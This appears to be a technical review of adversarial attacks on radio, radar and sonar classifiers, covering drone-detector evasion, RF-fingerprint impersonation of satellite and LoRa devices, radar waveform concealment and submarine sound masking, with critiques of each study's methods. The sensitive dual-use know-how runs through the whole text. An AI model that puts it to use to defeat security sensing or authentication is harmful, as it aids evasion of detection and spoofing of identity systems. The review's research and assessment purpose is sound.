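Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, collected more than 30 million samples of 21 modulations sent over real links indoors and outdoors. A ten-step white-box PGD attack on this data cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 87.6% to 9.7% outdoors and from 78.4% to 11.1% indoors. A transformer's accuracy fell almost as much. The receiver in this study uses the classifier's label to choose how to demodulate, so wrong labels also corrupt the message. With the convolutional network, bit errors outdoors rose from 3.9% to 49.4%, about the rate of guessing. Real fading in the signal evidently does not protect a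 classifier, but a perturbation computed for recorded data does not have to pass through a radio channel itself. Li and colleagues also transmitted an attack in real time against a version of the transformer trained to resist it, and report that this version withstood the attack.

Most simulations in this field use the RML2016.10a dataset, in which many of the broadcast-style AM and FM signals contain only noise or a flat line, even at high SNR. A network cannot reliably label such signals, so it gets some of them wrong even without an attack. These errors count in plain accuracy figures but not in fooling rates.

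### A trial without a shared clock

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that find drones' radio signals in a plot of frequency against time and identify the type of drone. They tried to hide one type while the detectors continued to report the others. Commercial drones run on their own clocks, so this test avoided the main weakness of Sandler and colleagues' set-up. The detectors discard phase, so they should be less sensitive than a modulation classifier to phase errors in the perturbation.

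Gazit and colleagues designed a universal waveform of 65,536 IQ samples, about half a millisecond long, and transmitted it in a continuous loop. They shifted it randomly in time during design so that it would work at any delay. The attacker did not have the target networks but used five surrogates with the same architectures, trained on other recordings of the same drones.

The drones stood 3, 5 or 7 m from the receiving antenna in an office. Without the attack, each of the five detectors missed less than 10% of the target drone's signals. With it, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and between 71.5% and 90.7% in the other four. They missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

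The attack appeared stronger over the air than in simulation, where the same waveform at a PSR of -10 dB left the detectors with some ability to find the drone. The two tests used different measures, and the radio trial counted any detection below a fixed confidence as a miss, which may account for the difference. The perturbation might also have arrived with more power than intended. Gaussian noise of equal power did almost nothing in simulation, but the reported radio results include no such control, so excess power remains a possible explanation.

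The drones were also idling on fixed channels. If a drone changed channels in flight, the attacker would have to switch channels with it or spread the same power over more of the band.

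## Radar emitter identification and radio fingerprinting

Drone detectors only need to identify the type of transmitter. Electronic-warfare receivers identify types of radar, and some also try to distinguish individual radars of the same type. An opponent can alter the signal features that indicate a radar's type by changing the radar's settings, but receivers recognize individual radars by the effects of hardware imperfections, which are much harder to control.

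### What the two tasks rely on

A receiver that identifies a radar's type measures features chosen by the radar's designers, such as the carrier frequency, the pulse width, the interval between pulses, and any modulation within the pulse, such as a chirp. An operator can change many of these, but the radar must still serve its purpose. For example, if a radar sends a pulse every T seconds, an echo returns before the next pulse only from distances up to cT/2, where c is the speed of light. At one pulse per millisecond, this limit is 150 km. If the radar imitates a short-range type that sends a pulse every 0.1 ms, the limit falls to 15 km.

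*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that radars built from software-defined radios can change their settings from pulse to pulse, and that one platform could imitate several radars at once. Such a radar can mislead a radar-type classifier without any adversarial perturbation.

Specific emitter identification (SEI) looks for traces that nobody designed. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, describe how a transmitter adds them. The two branches that carry the in-phase and quadrature parts never match perfectly, so an intended signal x becomes

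x′ = μx + νx*

Here μ and ν depend on the mismatch in gain and phase. The second term, which contains the complex conjugate of x, is a faint mirror image of the signal's spectrum. The circuits then add leaked carrier and a stray tone, and the power amplifier distorts strong parts of the signal more than weak ones.

Other systems identify a transmitter by the brief transient it emits when it switches on, or by the frequency error of its oscillator. The frequency error is a poor identifier on its own, because it drifts with temperature and anyone can imitate it by retuning.

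These traces are weak. If one branch is 2% stronger than the other and the phase difference between them is off by 1°, the mirror image is about 38 dB below the signal. A perturbation with a PSR of -30 dB has almost six times the power of that image. This may explain why some attacks on fingerprinting succeed with so little power.

### Receiver, day and temperature

The classifier receives a transmitter's fingerprint mixed with the effects of the radio path and the receiver, so it may learn to recognise the receiver or the recording session instead of the transmitter. White and colleagues built their dataset so that others could test for this. They recorded pulses from 12 software-defined radios of the same model, bought as one batch, in a chamber that absorbs reflections. They used four receiver channels simultaneously, each with a different combination of antenna and amplifier.

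The researchers ran the first session on one day and repeated it exactly the next day. For a third session, they put the radios on a hot plate at 70 °C and let them transmit for about five minutes before recording.

The published results cover only the easiest case, in which the training and test pulses come from the same channel and session. At an SNR of 25 dB, the best network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.98. At 10 dB the score was 0.71 for plain pulses and 0.57 for chirps, and at 0 dB every classifier performed close to chance.

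Even the high scores may overstate how distinctive the hardware is. All of a radio's pulses of one kind came from a single four-second recording, so anything that changed between recordings could have helped the network tell the radios apart. White and colleagues also set each radio's analogue filter to half the chirp's bandwidth to exaggerate the differences between units.

They left the effects of receiver, day and temperature to future work, so the dataset does not yet show how much each one reduces accuracy. In another study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, networks learned to identify ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors. Trained on four days of recordings, the networks stayed above 92% accuracy on other days, but the devices were stationary and 2 m from the same receiver. Chen and colleagues warn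 that identification gets worse when the balance between direct and reflected signals differs from that in training.

Before testing an attack, an assessor should measure how much accuracy the classifier loses when the receiver changes or the transmitter warms up. Otherwise, the assessor may count those errors as successes for the attacker.

### Disruption

Attackers can have three aims. Disruption makes a system reject or misidentify a genuine transmitter. Impersonation makes the system accept the attacker's transmissions as someone else's. Concealment only requires that an eavesdropper fail to recognise the sender.

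Disruption is the easiest attack because the attacker does not have to reproduce a particular fingerprint. Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked SATIQ, a system that authenticates messages from Iridium communications satellites, in *SATversary*. SATIQ reduces each message's header to a short list of numbers and accepts the message if these are close enough to the numbers for a stored example from the same transmitter. The researchers set the threshold so that SATIQ accepted 95% of genuine messages.

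They then used gradient descent to design an interfering signal that would push many different messages away from their stored examples. While designing it, they filtered the signal to a realistic bandwidth and rotated its phase at random. The signal made SATIQ reject half of the new messages at a PSR between -40 and -30 dB. In earlier work, Gaussian noise had the same effect only at about -2.7 dB, at least 500 times as much power.

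The main benefit of the designed signal is that it is harder to notice than noise. The power it saves matters less. Suppose a satellite is 780 km overhead, the attacker is 1 km from the ground station, and the station's antenna is equally sensitive to both. Noise at -2.7 dB then takes about a millionth of the satellite's radiated power, which any radio can supply. But noise that strong prevents the receiver from decoding about half of the messages, which an operator would notice. The designed signal stays below the noise floor and leaves the messages readable, so the operator sees them fail authentication for no obvious reason.

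The attacker in this test knew the model's parameters and could time the signal to arrive with the header. The researchers used recorded satellite messages and real radios. They sent the signals through a cable and a channel emulator, which imitates fading, rather than over the air.

The LoRa study tested an attacker with less knowledge. The researchers designed a universal perturbation using their own ten devices and a surrogate network, then tested it on a different network trained on ten other devices. At a PSR of -18 dB, that network misidentified 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% under noise of the same strength. The test accounted for the attacker using the first two of a packet's eight repeated opening symbols to detect it.

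This was still a digital attack, because the researchers added the perturbation to the processed spectrogram and never transmitted it. The PSR therefore compares spectrogram values, not the power an attacker would need to transmit. Raising the PSR further did not push the success rate above about 90%, because strong universal perturbations made the classifier assign every packet to the same device, and with ten devices that is correct for one packet in ten.

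The victim's design mattered more than its similarity to the surrogate. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, a perturbation designed on a convolutional network fooled a slightly smaller version of that network on only 57% of packets, but fooled a recurrent network, which processes the signal step by step, on 81%. The paper attributes good transfer to similar architectures, which doesn't explain this result. The recurrent networks may have been easier to fool.

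### Impersonation

An attacker who impersonates a transmitter by replaying its signal also distorts that signal with their own hardware. If the victim's transmitter turns a signal x into v(x), and the attacker's transmitter applies a distortion a, the replayed recording arrives as a(v(x)). To match the original, the attacker has to apply the inverse of a before transmitting, but measuring a requires a receiver, which adds its own distortions.

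Expensive signal generators can copy a signal well enough to reproduce its fingerprint in the laboratory, according to Smailes and colleagues. They studied an attacker with ordinary software-defined radios, a suitable one of which costs about $440. Their first attack used gradient descent to correct messages that had already passed through the radios. SATIQ accepted fewer than 10% of the corrected messages until the corrections were strong enough to replace the original message.

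They then trained one network to alter messages before transmission and a second to distinguish the altered messages from genuine ones. Every altered message passed through the real radios during training, so the first network could learn to compensate for the radios' effects. The table gives SATIQ's *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts replays as often as it wrongly rejects genuine messages. A rate of 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

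| Path between the radios | Plain replay | Replay altered by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Emulated rural channel with a direct path | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated city channel without a direct path | 26.4% | 26.5% |

SATIQ was poor at detecting plain replays over the cable, so the attacker's hardware alone gave it little protection. Fading made replays easier to detect. The network offset most of this effect in the rural channel but almost none of it in the urban one.

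The attacker's hardware did leave a trace, but SATIQ made little use of it. The second network separated replays from genuine messages with an equal error rate of 0.4%, even when the researchers used other radios of the same model. On an older set of replays from different equipment, its error rate was 15.9%, compared with 7.7% for SATIQ. The second network had apparently learned to recognize one kind of radio rather than replays in general.

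Smailes and colleagues also considered an attacker who changes the stored examples instead of the transmission. SATIQ can update an example when a message differs moderately from it. A series of designed messages, each slightly closer to the attacker's fingerprint, could shift the example until SATIQ accepted the attacker. The attacker would need a way to get the first messages into the system.

Impersonation looks much easier in digital tests because the altered signal never passes through a transmitter. In the LoRa study, a white-box PGD attack made a network attribute 71.6% of packets to one chosen device at a PSR of -25 dB, and 98.9% at -5 dB.

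*Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2024) has the same gap, because its "rogue" signals carry no fingerprint from an attacker's radio. Sagduyu and Erpek generated them in software by drawing new samples that closely matched another team's outdoor recordings of two LoRa devices. A network distinguished the rogue signals from genuine ones about 98% of the time.

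Sagduyu and Erpek also attacked the network that tells the two devices apart. An FGSM perturbation at -3 dB, half the signal's power, caused it to misclassify 98.7% of signals. After adversarial training, the figure fell to 0.3%.

That recovery is suspiciously high, because the retrained network misclassified 4% of clean signals and an attack should not make signals easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The researchers caution that the defence may not work against other attacks.

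Restuccia and colleagues' 2020 work on altered waveforms covered fingerprinting as well as modulation. Their white-box tests used signals from Wi-Fi devices and from ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. One form of their attack passes the sender's waveform through a short digital filter instead of adding a perturbation:

y[n] = Σ φₖ x[n − k]

The attacker chooses a filter defined by a few complex numbers φₖ, and the same filter works on any message. A sender can easily apply it before transmitting. The radio path acts on the signal in the same way, and the intended receiver already corrects for that, so it can correct for much of the filter too.

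This kind of filter can't cancel the mirror image or the amplifier's distortion, because neither is a delayed and scaled copy of the signal. A fingerprinting system that removes the effects of the radio path before classification, as the LoRa system does, might also remove the filter's effect.

### Concealment from an eavesdropper

A sender may want to hide its identity from an eavesdropper but still be recognised by its intended receiver. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies this from the eavesdropper's side. It uses recordings of 30 Wi-Fi transmitters, five of them trusted, and the classifier only had to decide whether a transmitter was trusted. The sender adds a perturbation designed using the intended receiver's neural network. That receiver has a second neural network to remove the perturbation, but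 the eavesdropper does not.

The perturbation reduced the accuracy of an eavesdropper unaware of it from about 88% to as low as 30% under FGSM and 20% under PGD. However, 20% is poor concealment when there are only two possible answers, because an eavesdropper who discovered the perturbation could reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time.

Yuan and Sahay restored much of the accuracy by giving the eavesdropper a plot of frequency against time instead of raw IQ samples. The perturbations mainly changed the highest or lowest frequencies, depending on how the sender limited their size, while the new classifier relied mostly on the frequencies in between. Under PGD, its accuracy settled near 80% when its design differed from the sender's receiver, but fell to about 60% when the two networks shared a design.

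The published precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the test signals belonged to one class, so a classifier that always chose that class would score about 75%. The 80% result is only slightly better than that, and the 60% result is worse. The method clearly stops the perturbation from reversing the classifier's answers, but it is less clear how much identifying information survives.

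When the sender knew the eavesdropper's new classifier and designed the perturbation on the frequency plot, it brought accuracy back down to a low level. A real sender would seldom know the classifier, because an eavesdropper has no reason to reveal its software.

Yuan and Sahay say the perturbation causes no bit errors because it changes only the preamble, the known sequence at the start of a Wi-Fi packet. But a receiver uses the preamble to measure the radio path before it decodes the rest of the packet. A perturbation at -20 dB would put an error of about 10% into that measurement. This would degrade reception much as noise 20 dB below the signal would, and dense modulations might not tolerate it.

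The perturbations were added to existing recordings, so they never passed through a transmitter's amplifier or filter, which could have distorted them. Searches found no over-the-air test of adversarial perturbations against Wi-Fi fingerprinting.

### Hiding a radar's waveform type

There is less evidence on radar pulses than on communications devices. Searches found only simulated attacks on recognisers of radar waveforms or jamming, and none of these attacks targets a network that uses sequences of pulse widths and intervals.

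In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) considered a radar that hides its waveform from an intercepting receiver. The receiver's network uses a coloured plot of frequency against time to classify the waveform as a chirp, a Barker code (a pattern of phase reversals) or a Costas code (a pattern of frequency hops).

The plot discards phase, so an altered plot does not specify a waveform for the radar to transmit. Ma and colleagues therefore compute how the classifier's loss depends on the complex numbers behind the plot, adjust those numbers, and convert the result back into a waveform. The conversion is inexact because the plot's time slices overlap, as they do in micro-Doppler plots, so a fair test has to recompute the plot from the final waveform and classify the recomputed plot.

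When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, most of the attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of signals. Many of the results for attacks transferred to other networks are at or very close to 66.67%. Because the three waveforms are equally common, this is the error rate of a network that gives every signal the same label. The perturbations may therefore have had this effect on the target networks, which would still hide a radar but would not let its operator choose the label it receives. The study reports no test of whether the altered pulses still work for the radar itself.

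### Fooling a jamming recogniser

Some radars use a neural network to classify the jamming they face so that they can choose a countermeasure. A jammer that causes a misclassification may provoke the wrong countermeasure. Because the jammer alters its own signal, it can align the perturbation with that signal exactly.

In *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self-Adaption DeepFool Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Li and Zhang (2024) searched for the smallest change to a jamming waveform that would cause a classification error. They report that this significantly reduced the accuracy of three common types of network without making the jamming less effective.

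In a larger study from October 2026, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues assumed a jammer that does not know the radar's network. Their method cuts the signal into segments and designs a perturbation for each one separately, so that the perturbation does not depend on long patterns that only one network might use. At each step, the method shifts the segment slightly in time, rotates its phase and adds noise. They used each of nine networks as a surrogate to attack the other eight. The average success rate was 10.36% higher than that of the best existing method.

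The jamming in this study creates false targets, which the perturbation must preserve. Xing and colleagues passed the altered signal through a simulated matched filter, which compresses each copy of the radar's pulse into a short peak. The strongest peak lost no power, and the background rose by less than the radar detector's tolerance.

Almost any weak perturbation would pass this check. If the pulse's length multiplied by its bandwidth is 1,000, the filter strengthens a copy of the pulse by 30 dB relative to a signal that does not resemble it. A perturbation that starts 20 dB below the jamming therefore ends up 50 dB below the peak. The recognisers in this study take their input before the filter. One that took it afterwards would receive very little of the perturbation, so an assessor needs to know where in the radar the recogniser gets its input.

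## Sonar and other acoustic classifiers

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 m/s, roughly 200,000 times slower than a radio wave, and most ship noise has far lower frequencies than radar. Precise timing is therefore much easier for an attacker. A phase error of 60° is a timing error of 17 picoseconds at 10 GHz but 0.17 milliseconds at 1 kHz, and an ordinary sound card can stay within the latter. Predicting how the sea will change a sound on its way to the classifier is harder, and most published attacks on sonar do not account for these changes.

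### What a sonar classifier receives

Passive sonar listens without emitting sound. A ship's engines and pumps make steady tones, while its propeller makes a broadband hiss that pulses as the blades turn. A four-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces eight pulses a second. Analysts use a LOFAR plot to show the tones as narrow lines over time and a DEMON spectrum to find the pulse rate. *UA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models on underwater sound, describes a dataset that uses both to identify individual ships.

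Active sonar sends a pulse and times the echo. Lower frequencies reach farther but show less detail, as Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*. An underwater vehicle with *side-scan sonar* sends pulses to both sides and builds an image of the seabed line by line as it moves. As in SAR, objects appear as bright echoes with dark shadows behind them, and speckle makes the image grainy.

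Most attack research on ship noise concerns networks that classify spectrograms. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, follow the usual path from recording to network:

1. Convert the recording to 16,000 samples per second and cut it into pieces of 5 seconds.
2. Divide each piece into short slices and compute the strength of each frequency in each slice.
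3. Combine the frequencies into 128 overlapping Mel bands.
4. Scale the values to a standard spread and pass them to the network as an array of 512 by 128.

The third step computes

M(i, m) = Σ F(i, k) · |X(k, m)|

where X(k, m) is the Fourier coefficient at frequency k in slice m, F(i, k) is the weight that band i gives to that frequency, and the sum runs over k. The vertical bars discard the phase. If the bands cover 0 to 8 kHz, their centres are about 14 Hz apart at the bottom and 170 Hz apart at the top.

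### Editing the spectrogram

Feng and colleagues trained four networks on this input and then attacked them. ResNet18 and DenseNet169 are convolutional networks, and STM and UATRT are transformers designed for underwater sound. They used 1,007 training pieces and 433 test pieces from ShipsEar, in five classes including background noise, and 7,000 training pieces and 3,000 test pieces from DeepShip, in four classes. Pieces of the same recording could end up in both the training and test sets, which tends to inflate accuracy.

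Without an attack, all four networks scored above 90% on ShipsEar and at least 78% on DeepShip. The researchers then used FGSM and PGD with full knowledge of each network and counted any wrong label as a success. The strength α limits the change to each value in the scaled spectrogram. The table gives accuracy on ShipsEar.

| Network | FGSM, α = 0.01 | FGSM, α = 0.06 | PGD, α = 0.01 | PGD, α = 0.06 |
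|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.5% | 13.2% | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet169 | 67.9% | 5.5% | 53.1% | 2.8% |
| STM | 31.6% | 20.1% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 15.9% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% |

Feng and colleagues report that projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks reduced accuracy by about 70% across the two datasets, ShipsEar and DeepShip. UATRT's accuracy fell by more than 90 percentage points on ShipsEar. On DeepShip, PGD reduced the accuracy of every network except STM to nearly 0%.

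STM's accuracy under PGD stays near 20% from α = 0.02 upward. With five classes of similar size, a network that gave every piece the same label would also score about 20%. A white-box attack that stops improving as its limit grows may have stalled, so this plateau is weak evidence that STM is robust.

The attacks produced the kinds of errors the networks were already prone to. On ShipsEar, the attacked networks did poorly at separating small craft, such as motorboats and sailboats, from passenger vessels. On DeepShip, they misclassified many tankers as cargo ships, which might not matter to a harbour authority. The study did not test whether an attacker could choose the label.

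The study concludes that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks to small perturbations, but it scaled their inputs differently. The spectrograms had a standard deviation of 0.5 for the transformers and 1 for the convolutional networks, so the same α was twice as large (6 dB higher) relative to the transformers' data. In a separate test, the networks generally resisted attack better with a standard deviation of 1. Feng and colleagues suggest that the narrower spread amplifies high-frequency perturbations, but a simpler explanation is that α was larger relative to the data.

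The reported perturbation strengths should also be treated with caution. FGSM changes every value by α, so raising α from 0.01 to 0.06 should lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 15.6 dB, but the published ratios fall by only 7 to 8.4 dB. These ratios are also calculated from spectrogram values, so they do not give the PSR at a hydrophone. The study calls the perturbations imperceptible to human hearing, but they exist only as spectrograms, so nobody could have listened to them.

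### From an altered spectrogram to a sound

An attacker at sea has to find a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and one may not exist. As in a micro-Doppler plot, neighbouring slices usually share samples, so they cannot change independently. The low Mel bands also overlap. A 25-millisecond slice, a common choice, cannot separate tones much less than 40 Hz apart. The lowest bands are only about 14 Hz apart, so a sound that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours. FGSM and PGD do not account for these constraints and may raise one band while lowering the next.

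As with a radar range profile, lowering a value is much harder than raising it. An attacker can raise a band's level by 1 dB by adding unrelated noise with 26% of the power already there. Lowering it by 1 dB requires sending a copy of the ship's sound in that band, at 11% of its amplitude and with the phase reversed. To do this, the attacker has to know the ship's sound as it will arrive at the hydrophone.

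The sea then changes whatever the attacker emits. If a loudspeaker is 5 m below the surface and a hydrophone is 50 m deep and 1 km away, sound reaches the hydrophone both directly and by reflection from the surface. The reflected path is 0.5 m longer, and the reflection reverses the sound's sign. At 1.5 kHz the extra distance is half a wavelength, so the two arrivals reinforce each other and nearly double the amplitude. At 3 kHz it is a full wavelength, so they almost cancel. If the hydrophone is 2 km away, the extra distance shrinks to 0.25 m and the 3 kHz arrivals reinforce each other.

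A ship that plays a perturbation from its own hull still has this problem, because the loudspeaker and the propeller are in different places. If the propeller is 5 m deep and the loudspeaker 2.5 m deep, a hydrophone 1 km away receives almost none of the propeller's sound at 3 kHz but a strong perturbation. The PSR then varies with frequency and range, and with the hydrophone's depth, which the attacker may not know. Waves on the surface and reflections from the seabed complicate the pattern further.

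Motion matters more for sound than for radio. A source approaching at 5 m/s, about 10 knots, compresses its sound by 0.33%. Over a 5-second recording, the perturbation drifts 17 milliseconds early, which is more than the roughly 10 milliseconds between slices. A perturbation played from a stationary loudspeaker lacks the ship's Doppler shift, unlike one played from the ship itself.

Seawater also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones. The loss is roughly 1 dB per kilometre near 10 kHz and less than a tenth of that at 1 kHz. A perturbation that relies on the upper Mel bands could lose much of its strength at long range.

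Many naval systems use an array of hydrophones and combine their outputs to listen in one direction. The array weakens a perturbation from any other direction, and an operator may see the perturbation's source on a separate bearing. The attacker also cannot inspect the array's shape or the processing between the hydrophones and the network.

A tester can simulate some of these effects. Sea recordings mix the ship's sound with the effects of the sound's path through the water, but a simulation can treat them separately. UA-Bench creates synthetic sources and passes them through BELLHOP, a program that calculates how sound travels given the depths, the distance, the boundaries and the speed of sound at each depth. To test an attack, the tester could add the perturbation at the source, repeat the calculation for many distances and depths, and give the classifier a spectrogram computed from each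 final waveform.

### Hiding a simulated submarine

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, include the water in the design of the attack. A submarine wants to pass a detector that uses a neural network to decide whether a submarine is present. A separate loudspeaker near the submarine emits an interfering sound. The pressure u in the water follows the wave equation

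∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t)·δ(x − xᵢ) + g(t)·δ(x − xₛ)

Here c is the speed of sound, f is the interfering sound, g is the submarine's noise, and the two δ terms place the sources at xᵢ and xₛ. This is a simulated physical attack, because the attacker controls only f and can change the spectrogram only by playing sound from the loudspeaker into the simulated water.

A full simulation of the water for every trial sound would take too long. The wave equation is linear, so Bassett and colleagues calculate once how any sound from each source reaches the detector. They then repeat three steps:

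1. Combine the two sounds as they arrive, compute the spectrogram and find the network's loss.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each sample of f.
3. Adjust f to raise the loss, and remove any frequencies that the loudspeaker is not allowed to emit.

This shortcut works only if the detector stays still. Bassett and colleagues report that the resulting sounds fooled several kinds of model under various physical conditions and barely changed the spectrogram.

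The attacker has to know accurately how much closer the loudspeaker is to the detector than the submarine is. Here the difference is 7.85 m, so the loudspeaker's sound arrives 5.1 milliseconds earlier, and the search allows for this delay. If the real loudspeaker were 0.76 m closer still, its sound at 1 kHz would arrive with the opposite phase, and a component meant to cancel the submarine's noise would add to it. The attacker also has to know the network and the submarine's noise in advance.

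The simulated sea is much simpler than a real one. It is a flat square 100 m on a side, without a surface or seabed to reflect sound, and both sources stay still in the basic set-up. The calculation divides the square into triangles about 1 m across. Such calculations usually need about ten triangles per wavelength, so triangles of this size are small enough only for frequencies below about 150 Hz. Above that, the simulated sound may travel differently from real sound, and the attack could use frequencies up to 3 kHz. A finer three-dimensional model with a surface and a seabed would better test whether the attack could work at sea.

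### Sonar images

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) introduces an attack called LASA. A Lambertian surface scatters sound evenly in all directions. In the usual Lambertian model for side-scan sonar, the brightness of a point depends on how much sound reaches it, how well it reflects sound, and its angle to the sonar. LASA splits an image into three parameters, changes them in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and computes a new image from the changed parameters.

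The classifier, a ResNet-101 network, sorted images into three categories. A single step of LASA cut its accuracy to 7.3%, and the iterative version cut it to zero. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The paper reports that LASA did far better than existing attacks designed for photographs.

An attack that uses a reflection model may still require changes that are physically impossible. If the attacker can freely adjust reflectivity at every pixel, the model allows almost any brightness. The attack becomes more realistic only if the parameters stay within the range of real materials and shapes and remain the same when the sonar passes again from another direction. Someone would then have to cover an object with those materials, or reshape it, under water. Until a test includes these steps, LASA's results are best read as those of a digital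 attack that uses a physical model.

Sonar images can also lose information without an attacker. Aubard and colleagues describe a vehicle surveying at the surface in windy weather. Its sonar sometimes came out of the water. This left black lines across the image, and the detection network missed a wall.

### Defences designed for sonar

Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) address a similar failure in *ROSAR*. Their method uses PGD to find images that violate a chosen safety requirement, including ones that resemble this loss of signal, and retrains the detector on them. It improved robustness by only up to 1.85%, but it tests the network against a fault that the sonar produces. LASA's examples also made a classifier more robust when added to its training data.

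Feng and colleagues propose two changes to the input. One replaces the Mel values with *Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* (MFCCs), which summarise the overall shape of each slice's spectrum. With this input, the networks lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger, particularly at strengths below 0.04. At 0.06, however, accuracy fell below 20% for the convolutional networks and below 30% for the transformers. The comparison used the same α for both inputs, but that value may represent a different fraction of each.

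The other proposal is to scale the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1. This probably offers little protection against a real sound. The scaling happens after the hydrophone, so it enlarges the ship's signal and the attacker's perturbation equally. A better test of both proposals would add the same set of perturbations to the waveforms and then compute each kind of input from the perturbed waveforms.

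Other sonar research trains networks to handle noise. *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduces noise during training to help a network find objects in sonar images. The survey by Aubard and colleagues reports a gain of 8.9% in mean average precision. *Advancing underwater acoustic target recognition via adaptive data pruning and smoothness-inducing regularization* (2023) uses white noise to train ship classifiers whose outputs change less when the input changes slightly. Such training may help at sea, but training with strong noise did not protect the micro-Doppler networks from PGD.

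*Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial" to describe a training method meant to make ship recognition robust to natural influences, not to deliberate attacks.

Kurtin and Yu (2021) come closer to such a defence with a network that recognises the calls of North Atlantic right whales in recordings from buoys. They describe both training on attacked images and passing every image through a lossy transformation that removes small perturbations. For underwater systems with more than one sensor, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) suggests comparing acoustic, optical and magnetic data for signs of an attack. For example, making a submarine sound like a fishing boat would not change its magnetic field.

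### Drones, gunshots and loudspeakers in air

Acoustic classifiers on land detect drones, gunshots and other events. A two-bladed drone rotor turning 100 times a second produces its lowest tone at 200 Hz and others at multiples of that frequency. Changing the rotor speed would shift these tones and the micro-Doppler signature. A loudspeaker mounted on the drone to alter the sound would add weight, and the rotors might drown it out.

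A gunshot's muzzle blast lasts a few milliseconds and is extremely loud. To hide another person's shot, an attacker would need a perturbation that works whenever the shot comes and is loud enough to affect the classifier's output despite the blast. Setting off a false alarm is easier, because a simple decoy, such as a recording of a shot, may be enough.

Some audio networks take the sound wave itself as input, so an attacker does not have to turn a spectrogram back into sound. Abdoli proposes two methods for designing universal perturbations in a thesis on such networks. A loudspeaker can play these perturbations directly, although the loudspeaker's response and the surroundings will alter them.

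Experiments on speech recognition have measured how much these effects matter. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) creates its attack by altering the features of recorded speech and turning them back into sound with a program called a vocoder. The researchers played 100 utterances from three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them indoors with smartphones. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% on the ordinary recordings and 78.23% on the altered ones.

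An attack that starts from features can therefore still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, but the test conditions were favourable. The phone faced the loudspeaker, the volume stayed fixed, and the attacker controlled the entire sound, so did not have to align a perturbation with someone else's sound. The test also did not include speech passed through the vocoder without an attack, which would have shown how many errors the vocoder itself caused.

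Attackers can prepare a perturbation for unknown rooms by designing it for many rooms at once. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) does this with 615 measured room responses, each of which records how a room changes a sound between its source and a microphone. Random phase rotations similarly made universal radio perturbations work over the air. An attack at sea would need a similar collection of measured or simulated underwater paths.

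A limit on loudness is also harder to apply when the sound has to cross a room. In simulations, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, kept perturbations below the threshold of hearing by reducing any part of the spectrogram that was too strong. When the sound had to travel through a room, they had to search for a waveform that would meet the limit after the room had changed it. A sonar attacker trying to go unnoticed by a trained listener would face the same problem over a much longer path.

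### No trial under water

Searches found no tank or sea trials of adversarial attacks on sonar classifiers, though navies may have run some without publishing them. In their survey, Aubard and colleagues count four papers on adversarial methods for sonar and describe none of them as a physical trial. Their count does not include Bassett and colleagues' simulation or Kurtin and Yu's whale classifier. In March 2026, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* still listed perturbations that obey the physics of underwater sound as a research gap.

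A small tank would be a poor substitute for the sea because echoes from its walls would run through the whole recording. In a tank 10 m long, an echo that travels an extra 10 m arrives less than 7 milliseconds after the direct sound. A lake or a quiet harbour would be more realistic. The tester could record a boat alone, then with the perturbation, and then with noise of the same power and frequency content. Repeating the recordings with the same perturbation at several distances and hydrophone depths would show whether it works beyond the sound path the attacker designed it for.

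## Checking whether a reported success rate can be trusted

A high success rate may come from a well-designed attack, from a classifier that any disturbance would confuse, or from test data that the classifier had largely memorised. The table lists checks in the order an assessor can work through them. Most need only the published paper.

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Control for the design | No result for noise, a shuffled perturbation or random objects, or a control weaker than the attack |
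| Control for the processing | Attacked inputs went through a conversion that clean inputs skipped |
| Strength of the attack | One step does as well as many, or success stops rising as the limit grows |
| Training and test data | A random split of similar images, or of pieces cut from longer recordings |
| Shortcuts | High accuracy with the target removed |
| Sample size | Many test pieces from few objects or recordings |
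| Metric | Accuracy under attack without clean accuracy |
| Attacker's knowledge | A surrogate trained on the victim's own data |
| Classes | One average and no breakdown |
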